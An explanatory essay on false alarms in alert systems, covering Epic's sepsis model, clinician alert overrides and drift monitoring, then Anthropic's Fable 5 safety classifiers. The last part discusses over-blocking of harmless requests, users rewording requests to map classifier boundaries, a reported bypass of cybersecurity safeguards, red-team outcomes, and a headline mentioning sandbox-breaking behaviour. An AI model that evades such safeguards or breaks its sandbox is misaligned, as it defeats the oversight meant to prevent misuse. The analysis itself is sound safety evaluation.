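The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and detected 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. The alerts could have sped up treatment for the 183 detected patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but those patients made up only about one in 38 stays with an alert.

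Researchers usually summarise the performance of such models with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. In the bell-curve model, the rates in the table correspond to a d′ of about 0.5, compared with an estimated d′ of at least 1 for American tornado forecasters facing difficult storms.

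Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold with fewer false positives would be appropriate for doctors and nurses. But with a d′ of 0.5, a higher threshold would not have helped much. If Michigan had raised it until only 5% of harmless stays set off an alert, the bell curves imply that false alarms would have fallen from 6,128 to about 1,800. Detection would have fallen from 33% to about 13%, and 85% of the alerts would still have been false.

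The definition of sepsis accounts for part of the disagreement, and Singh acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. At a hospital that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, which is closer to Epic's training target, a threshold of 5 detected 86% of cases, and 34% of alerts were correct. Most later evaluations produced results closer to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with over 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model detected 14.7% of cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

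### Alerts that follow the doctor

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's apparent skill came from doctors' suspicions. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and evaluated the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Scores included | AUROC | Probability of detection | Alerts that were correct |
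|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers counted only the scores from before the first order, 5% of alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, alerts for randomly chosen patients would have been correct about as often.

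The last row may be a slightly harsh test of the model. Early in a stay the record contains fewer test results, which would make any model less accurate, and a doctor who orders a blood culture has not necessarily recognised sepsis. Even so, most of the accuracy in the first row is of little use to a doctor deciding whether to start treatment. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits for patients. Both claims can be true, because a late alert might still prompt a nurse to check that the antibiotics have arrived.

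### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. The company said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that it had switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and a standard score of organ function worsens by at least two points. The new model combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. The change should weaken the link between the score and doctors' actions but may not remove it, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among the inputs.

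In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had tuned the updated model. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
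| Threshold for 60% detection | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged visits that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version is clearly better. At the same level of detection, only 7% to 14% of the visits that the old one flagged were flagged correctly. When Wong and colleagues moved the deadline forward to the doctor's first order, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, but 74% to 87% of flagged visits were still false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

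A score of 14 at Michigan and a score of 37 at Emory gave the same probability of detection. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the criteria before the model had produced a usable score.

The lead times may also be too short. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. If that is typical, half of the correct alerts at Emory came at least 5 hours after clinicians would have wanted to act. Sepsis-3 is a better target than billing codes, but it is still a late proxy for when treatment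 should begin.

The measured accuracy of the alerts also depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the new version ran without local tuning and without showing its scores to staff. At a threshold of 25, 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed within 8 hours of each hourly score, only 4% of positive predictions were correct. The AUROC was 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second. Counting patients gives higher figures because it ignores the false alerts that a patient set off days before developing sepsis, even though a nurse would have had to answer them.

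More than 100 health care organisations still used the original model in August 2025, compared with 95 on the new one. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Tuttle's team measured whether the new alerts save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of various systems, found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had alerts. Hospitals may also improve their sepsis care in other ways when they introduce an alert, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference. Checking a patient takes a few minutes and untreated sepsis can kill, so an alert that is false four times in five may well be worth responding to if staff have time.

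### How often clinicians dismiss alerts

Clinicians divide their attention between sepsis alerts and warnings about drug interactions, allergies, doses and overdue tests. They override, or dismiss, a large share of these warnings.

| Alert | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Drug interactions, across several health systems | 49% to 96%, median 87% |
| High blood pressure in patients with kidney disease | 60% (742 of 1,243) |
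| Painkillers unsuited to a patient's genes | 37% (882 of 2,361) |

The first row comes from *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review that cites older research. The other two rows are direct counts from *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* and *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. The painkiller alert, which has the lowest rate, fires only for patients with a known genetic result. Even so, responses to it varied widely. Family and internal medicine doctors overrode it 52% of the time, and emergency staff overrode it 4% of the time.

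Overrides are a poor measure of false alarms. In 283 of the 742 overrides of the blood pressure alert, clinicians said they would measure the pressure again. In another 188 they said they planned to review the chart, and in 179 that they wanted to talk to the patient first. Most of them had apparently read the alert and thought about it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore warns against equating overrides with alert fatigue. A clinician may also accept an alert only because that is the quickest button to click.

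Direct evidence of alert fatigue is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and those with the most alerts may also have had the sickest patients and the least time.

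Hospitals have tried several ways to reduce the load:

- **Tiers.** Only the most serious alerts interrupt the clinician, and the rest appear as icons or notes in the record. Some hospitals also require a written reason for overriding a top-tier alert.
- **Delays.** After one alert, the software stays silent about the same patient for a set time.
- **Grouping.** Staff review a list of high-risk patients together instead of answering each alert separately.
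- **Repair and removal.** Staff look for alerts with high override rates and correct or retire them.

Many false alerts come from a badly chosen trigger. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant to identify inpatients with suicidal thoughts but fired on any diagnosis of depression in the patient's long-term problem list, whatever the reason for admission. At an academic hospital described in a review of drug alerts, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission and later judged 92% clinically insignificant. More selective criteria cut the number of alerts by 75%.

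Delays between alerts can also make the alerts less accurate. Wong and colleagues estimated that blocking new alerts for 8 hours after each sepsis alert would greatly reduce their number, though it would not make the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same delay, the hour-by-hour AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the delay then suppresses the alert that would have been correct. One possible remedy is to let a further sharp rise in the score trigger an alert during the delay, though this would increase the number of alerts.

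### COVID-19 and the fixed threshold

An alert threshold that suits a hospital's patients one month may not suit them the next. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They kept the threshold at 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

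| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be a share of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients who were sicker than before.

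Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they could not tell whether the extra alerts were false. COVID-19 causes fever, rapid breathing and organ failure, and more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Many of the alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger, and the alerts could even have become more accurate. But they could still have become less useful, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial infections and nurses already knew that these patients were very ill.

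### Measuring drift

Michigan relied on its nurses to notice the change. A hospital can also monitor the model with an automatic alarm, which has its own proxy and threshold. The proxy is usually data drift, a change over time in the data the model receives. It stands in for the harm, a loss of accuracy, which is harder to observe because it takes time to find out which patients had sepsis.

A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit-scoring models. An analyst divides the values of a score or an input into bins, often ten. If *e* is the share of cases in a bin during a reference period and *a* is the share now, then

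PSI = the sum over all bins of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*).

By a widely used rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a large one. The COVID-19 figures give a small example with two bins, patients with an alert and patients without one.

| Bin | *e* (before) | *a* (after) | *a* − *e* | ln(*a* ÷ *e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
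| Alert | 0.094 | 0.205 | 0.112 | 0.784 | 0.088 |
| No alert | 0.906 | 0.795 | −0.112 | −0.131 | 0.015 |

The PSI is about 0.10, only just in the "moderate" range, even though the share of patients with an alert had more than doubled and one hospital system had found the alerts unbearable. Two weeks later, when 23% of patients set off alerts, the PSI would have been 0.14. Using more bins can only raise the value, so a ten-bin index of the same scores might have exceeded 0.25.

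The formula gives the same result if *a* and *e* change places. A fall in the alert share from 20.5% to 9.4% would therefore also produce a PSI of 0.10, although nurses would welcome it. The index measures how much the data have changed but not whether the change is harmful.

The cut-offs also stay the same regardless of the number of cases. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of new cases. For a ward that checks 100 patients at a time, this is 0.09, and about a third of its checks would exceed 0.1 even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 patients, the average would be 0.0009, and there would be almost no false alarms.

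### Why significance tests raise so many false alarms

A significance test takes the sample size into account. It estimates the probability, called the *p*-value, that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and it raises an alarm if the *p*-value is below a limit such as 5%. In large samples, however, the test detects differences too small to matter.

Suppose the average age of a hospital group's patients rises from 52 years to 52 years and three months, and individual ages have a standard deviation of 20 years. If the analyst compares 1,000 patients from each period, *p* is about 0.78 and no alarm sounds. With 100,000 from each period, *p* is about 0.005 and the alarm sounds, although a three-month difference in age will hardly affect anyone's risk of sepsis. The PSI for the same change is below 0.001. The test has correctly detected a difference,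 and the alarm is false only because the hospital wanted to know about harm.

Testing many inputs also increases the number of false alarms. A model may have 100 inputs, known as features, and the analyst may test each one for drift. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, each check produces five false alarms on average. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Weekly checks would produce about 260 false alarms a year.

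The simplest correction is to divide the limit by the number of tests. Testing each of the 100 features at 0.05% keeps the chance of any false alarm in one check to at most 5%. But weekly checks would still produce an average of up to 2.6 false alarms a year, and a stricter limit makes real changes harder to detect. The correction also doesn't help with the three-month difference in age, because with enough patients that difference will trigger an alarm at any limit.

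### Tests for harmful change

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid both problems in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2022) by monitoring the model's errors instead of its inputs. Before deployment, they use cases with known outcomes to calculate an upper bound on the error rate. After deployment, they use each new case with a known outcome to update a lower bound on the current error rate. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the original upper bound by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. For example, with an upper bound of 11% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, it sounds only when the data show with high confidence that the error rate is now above 16%.

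Ordinary confidence bounds are valid for a single look at the data, so recalculating them daily creates a new chance of a false alarm each day. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use wider bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Many newer sequential tests get the same guarantee from a kind of bet. Suppose a hospital accepted its sepsis alerts on the understanding that at least 20% would be correct, and wants to detect a fall to 10%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and reviews the alerts in order, multiplying the stake by 0.5 for each correct alert and by 1.125 for each false one. If exactly 20% of alerts are correct, the stake does not grow on average, because 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1. A standard theorem, Ville's inequality, shows that the stake then has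 at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the hospital can sound the alarm at 20 and keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5% over the whole life of the system.

If the true share of correct alerts drops to 10%, this alarm will sound after roughly 80 reviewed alerts. If the share drops only to 15%, the alarm has about a one-in-four chance of never sounding, and when it does sound, it takes about 800 alerts on average. A designer has to decide in advance how much deterioration matters, just as a forecaster has to decide how much rotation justifies a warning.

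Both methods need labelled cases, whose true outcome somebody has established. Sepsis labels are slow to obtain and unreliable. Someone must also label a sample of patients who set off no alert, or the test cannot detect a rise in missed cases. An alert can also affect the label, because the Sepsis-3 studies count an infection as suspected only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert may persuade them to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured, although the sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the new model came into use.

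*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for hospitals and others that have no labels for their new cases. The test trains additional models that must agree with the deployed model on its original data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new cases. These models have little room to disagree about patients who resemble the old ones, but they can give different answers about unfamiliar patients because the original data do not determine what the prediction should be. The test raises an alarm if the disagreement is much greater than on a fresh sample of old patients.

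This test requires the original labelled data and the ability to train similar models, which a hospital with a proprietary product may not have. It can also miss a change in the disease itself. If the same test results now carry a different risk of sepsis, the inputs still resemble the original data, so the change doesn't make the models disagree. Another approach trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors and uses the estimates in place of labels. The false alarm guarantee then depends on how good the estimates are, so the monitor again relies on a proxy.

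These tests might not have raised an alarm at Michigan in April 2020, because they detect a rise in errors and the nurses were complaining about the number of alerts. If most of the extra alerts were correct, the error rate would not have revealed the problem, but a daily count of alerts would have.

### A calm day or a badly set threshold

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects public health data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths across the United States, and its reviewers check up to 5 million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group tried conventional alerts, which fired whenever a value was too many standard deviations from its recent average. Reviewers could not tell whether the alert threshold was working at all.

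The system produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, all of equal rank. When reviewers opened a series of alerts and found nothing interesting, they could not tell from the alerts whether the day was calm or the thresholds were badly set. Engineers would have had to retune the thresholds constantly because the volume and quality of the data kept changing. Tuning them to match reviewers' expectations would also have favoured the kinds of anomaly that reviewers already knew about. The reviewers gave up on the alerts and went back to inspecting charts by hand, guided partly by the news, and they missed events in smaller regions.

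The group then replaced the alerts with a ranking. The software scores each data point by how far it deviates from what was expected, on a scale that is comparable across regions and diseases, and lists the most unusual first. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the entries no longer seem worth the time. If even the first few are unremarkable, the day is probably calm. Reviewers still apply a threshold, but they choose it each day based on the data and the time they have.

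Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the previous system, and as many as 49 in a session instead of one or two. The previous system was inspection by hand, so this is not a comparison between ranking and a working set of alerts. Reviewers were also about five times as fast as with an earlier, plain ranked list, which suggests that better filters, maps and charts explain much of the gain. Only three reviewers took part, some of them from the design team, and Joshi and colleagues did not count the events that the reviewers missed.

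Ranking works only if a higher score means a better chance of finding a real problem, and an older hospital experiment supports that assumption. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) trained a program to flag treatment decisions that were unusual for a patient's condition, in case they were mistakes. A panel of 15 specialists reviewed a sample of 222 alerts from heart surgery patients and judged between 25% and 66% of them useful, depending on the type of alert. The share was highest for the most unusual decisions.

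A ranked list suits people who review data each morning. It is less suitable for a nurse with six patients, who needs to be interrupted when one of them deteriorates at 3 a.m., and an alert that interrupts requires a threshold. Hospitals can combine the two, with a high threshold for alerts that interrupt and a ranked watchlist for a team to review each shift. In the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each sepsis case if they counted only cases in the next 12 hours, but 4 to 8 if they counted cases at any later point in the stay. The score is therefore better at identifying which patients to watch than at identifying the hour when they need help.

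## The safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5

An AI company that blocks a request rarely finds out what the user would have done with the answer, whereas a hospital can check a sepsis alert against what later happened to the patient. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, faced this problem when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It believed that the model's skill in cybersecurity and biology could help attackers, so it added classifiers and deliberately made them strict enough to block many harmless requests. Anthropic has since reported several large cuts in the number of blocks, but not how many attacks the classifiers miss in everyday use.

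### How a request reaches a weaker model

Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is open to everyone. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. A further classifier covers work on building the most advanced language models. Mythos 5 has some of these classifiers removed and is available only to vetted organisations.

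Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity check. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model decides whether to block it, based on the conversation and the probe's verdict. Using two stages can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the probe flags 99% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and the second stage blocks 98% of the harmful conversations it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. Together they would block about 97% of harmful conversations but only 0.5% of harmless ones. The probe needs a low threshold because the second stage can't block harmful conversations that the probe misses.

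Anthropic writes rules for what a classifier should block and allow, which it calls a constitution, and prepares training examples that follow them. For cybersecurity, it collected exchanges that broke the rules and added simulated attacks, giving extra weight to long tasks in which the model works largely by itself. The design follows the company's earlier "constitutional classifiers". On previous models, the biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related requests.

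When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch the substitute was always Claude Opus 4.8, and the app told the user about the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves, so a false alarm can leave some users with a slightly worse answer and others with no answer.

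Falling back to Opus, the weaker model, inconveniences a legitimate user less than a refusal, which is a reason to accept more false alarms. But an attacker also gets whatever help Opus would provide, so the classifiers protect only against misuse that requires capabilities Opus lacks.

The classifiers use the topic and form of a request as a proxy for a cyberattack or weapon that may never exist. Beneficial and dangerous work can look identical, since a chemist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a toxic compound. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

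The form of a request can also matter. Later versions of Fable may search source code for security flaws, but not compiled programs, the machine-readable files that software companies distribute. Attackers often have only the compiled program, while defenders usually have the source. A hospital checking an old program whose source code is lost would still set off the classifier, even though its purpose is defensive.

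A user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that on two related models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one false alarm can affect many answers. If the user does change it back, the original text may trigger another fallback.

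### The safety margin

Anthropic sets the boundary of its classifiers so that they also block some requests it believes to be benign, and it calls this extra blocked area a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and ones that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

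A wider margin makes it less likely that a classifier's mistake lets a harmful request through. It also helps against jailbreaking, in which some users try to evade the classifiers on purpose. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks are narrow, so a request that slips past the boundary tends to fall in the margin and not among the dangerous requests.

The bell curves from the first section show why a margin helps against evasion. Suppose that harmful requests score on average 5 standard deviations higher than harmless ones (d′ = 5), and that disguising a harmful request lowers its score by 1.5 standard deviations.

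| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Disguised harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 97.7% | 69% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.9% | 93% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches few more ordinary harmful requests, but it catches most of the disguised ones that a threshold of 3 misses. It also blocks 17 times as many harmless requests. Tornado forecasters do not face this choice, because storms do not adapt to avoid detection.

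The third reason, according to Anthropic, was that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked so that people in other fields could use it.

Anthropic also argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but with less confidence than for earlier models. Under the cost-loss rule, a loss that large can justify blocking a request even if misuse is very unlikely. But Anthropic does not estimate the loss or the cost of a fallback, and most of the harm from a false alarm falls on users.

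### The hidden safeguards

At launch, the classifiers for language-model development gave users no notice when they intervened. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quoted the original statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The safeguards would make Claude less effective at tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards.

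If a safeguard is hidden, a researcher who gets a poor answer from Fable cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a classifier has interfered, and may draw the wrong conclusion about the model. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the developer loses a source of corrections.

After complaints, Anthropic changed the policy within two days of launch. From 11 June its system card described a visible fallback to an Opus model instead. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers for new threats.

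A developer that tells users when a request is blocked may have reason to set the boundary further from the requests it most wants to stop. Someone who sees a notice after each blocked request can keep changing the wording until the notice stops appearing, and so learn where the boundary is. If the safeguard is hidden, the same person has to judge from the quality of the answers. The wider margin causes more false alarms, but users at least know about them.

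### How Anthropic retuned the classifiers

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not give a figure for the increase.

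Anthropic maintains that the technique reached only into the safety margin, because several weaker models could produce the same results. If so, the margin worked as intended, since the researchers got past the boundary without obtaining anything especially dangerous. The government still saw a reason to intervene, and users got more false alarms. A developer may struggle to explain why it considers a breach of its safeguards harmless, especially when it has not published where the dangerous area begins.

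Anthropic updated the biology classifiers on 7 August. It had rewritten their rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data and retrained them. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, which by then was Opus 5.

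Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It was still not allowed to write exploits, the programs that use a vulnerability to break in.

The next version, Fable 5.2, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories made up nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

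These updates mixed three different kinds of change, as the table shows for the first three.

| Update | Boundary | Rules and training | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity | More harmless coding blocked | New classifier aimed at the reported behaviour | No change announced |
| August, biology | Moved closer to dual-use requests | Rules rewritten and classifier retrained | Professional research still blocked |
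| September, cybersecurity | Margin still wider than on Opus 5 | Fewer blocks on defensive coding | Finding flaws in source code now allowed |

Moving the classifier's boundary to allow more requests adds misses, as raising the threshold for tornado warnings did. Better rules and training data can reduce blocks without adding misses. A new permission also reduces blocks, even if the classifier gets no better at telling requests apart.

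Suppose the biology classifier had blocked 5% of harmless requests and Anthropic had cut this by 85%, to 0.75%, only by moving the boundary. With a d′ of 4.5, the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed would have risen about ninefold, from 0.2% to 1.9%. To achieve the same cut without any extra misses, Anthropic would have had to raise d′ to about 5.3. Anthropic says that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, which is too vague to show whether it moved the boundary or raised d′.

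The September figure has a similar problem. If 30 of every 100 interventions had been for finding flaws in source code, the new permission alone would have removed those 30. The other interventions would then have had to fall from 70 to 40, or by 43%, to produce the reported 60% reduction. Anthropic does not give the actual split.

### What the percentages count

All these reductions are Anthropic's own figures, and most are reductions in blocks or fallbacks. A block is a false alarm only if the request was harmless, and usually nobody has checked whether it was.

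Anthropic's use of "false positive" also varies. Its biology post defines one as a classifier firing on content outside the area it is meant to block. By that definition, a fallback for a virologist working on a vaccine is correct, because virology is inside the blocked area. By the standard used for tornado and sepsis alerts, it is a false alarm, because no harm would have followed. Elsewhere, Anthropic counts requests in the safety margin as false positives, even though it blocks them on purpose. A classifier could therefore have a very low false positive rate by the first definition even if nearly everyone it blocked was harmless.

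Anthropic also described the same figures in different ways. In August, it reported an 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks. In September, it applied that figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower group that leaves out researchers. It described the 60% cut in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* was more careful, saying that "some users" could see roughly 60% fewer.

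The two 60% cuts in cybersecurity blocks cannot be combined to conclude that only 16% of the original blocks remained (40% of 40%), because the first figure is for sessions in Claude Code and the second comes from tests across three products. The starting point is also uncertain, because the July classifier had increased the number of blocks. If it had increased them by half, for example, a 60% cut from the July level would have left 60% of the launch level, not 40%.

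### Sessions and requests

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request is lower. If a share *f* of requests triggers a fallback, independently of one another, then the share of sessions of *n* requests with at least one fallback is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of 20-request sessions trigger a fallback, about 0.26% of requests do, or one in 390. For 100-request sessions, the same 5% corresponds to about one request in 1,950. Conversely, if 5% of requests triggered a fallback, 64% of 20-request sessions would contain at least one. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards fire about 5% of the time on a user's "natural set of queries". Taken literally, that would be a much higher rate than Anthropic's.

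Fallbacks are not really independent, because they depend on the user's occupation. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 sessions belong to biologists and security specialists. If 38 of those 40 sessions and 12 of the other 960 contain a fallback, the overall rate is 5%, but it is 95% for the specialists and just over 1% for everyone else. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the classifiers are a nuisance even if both describe their experience accurately.

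Detection rates can also look better when measured per session rather than per request. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of the 410 attempts (99.3%), but the flag came after 27 turns on average. A late flag counts as a hit, like a tornado warning issued after touchdown, although some of the harm may already have happened. The delay may not have mattered much here, since Anthropic reports that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on its cybersecurity evaluations.

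Even with fewer than 5% of sessions flagged, nearly all the flagged sessions could be false alarms if attackers are rare, as with the imaginary monitor in the first section. The real share of attackers is unknown.

### What is known about misses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the cybersecurity classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful examples, meaning they flagged essentially all of them. But Anthropic chose the examples and wrote the policy that defines them as harmful. A test with nearly perfect scores also cannot show whether the next version is slightly better or worse, and it does not measure how many attackers get through in everyday use.

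The best evidence on false alarms comes from a sample of cybersecurity-related traffic to two older models. Anthropic used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, then tested which of them the classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. This is closer to a count of real false alarms than the number of fallbacks is, because the language model judged each session. But the language model is also an automated system applying Anthropic's own policy, so it may make the same mistakes as the classifiers.

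Outside testers have concentrated on whether they could defeat the safeguards:

- **The UK AI Security Institute**, a government body, tested Fable 5 before launch. Within hours its staff got answers to individual questions about attacks, and after about two more days they sometimes got several steps of an attack. They could not reliably complete long tasks in the time they had. The institute cautioned that these were interim results and did not measure how Fable compared with other models.
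- **Participants in a public competition** made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Two succeeded on a specific task, and none found a method that worked across tasks.
- **Trajectory Labs**, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and did not obtain a complete working exploit from that model alone.
- **Gray Swan**, another testing company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

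These tests measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, not what share of harmful requests the classifiers miss. They are mostly about cybersecurity. Anthropic selected or paid most of the testers and published their results itself. No outside organisation appears to have published a count of false alarms, or a miss rate for the retrained biology classifier.

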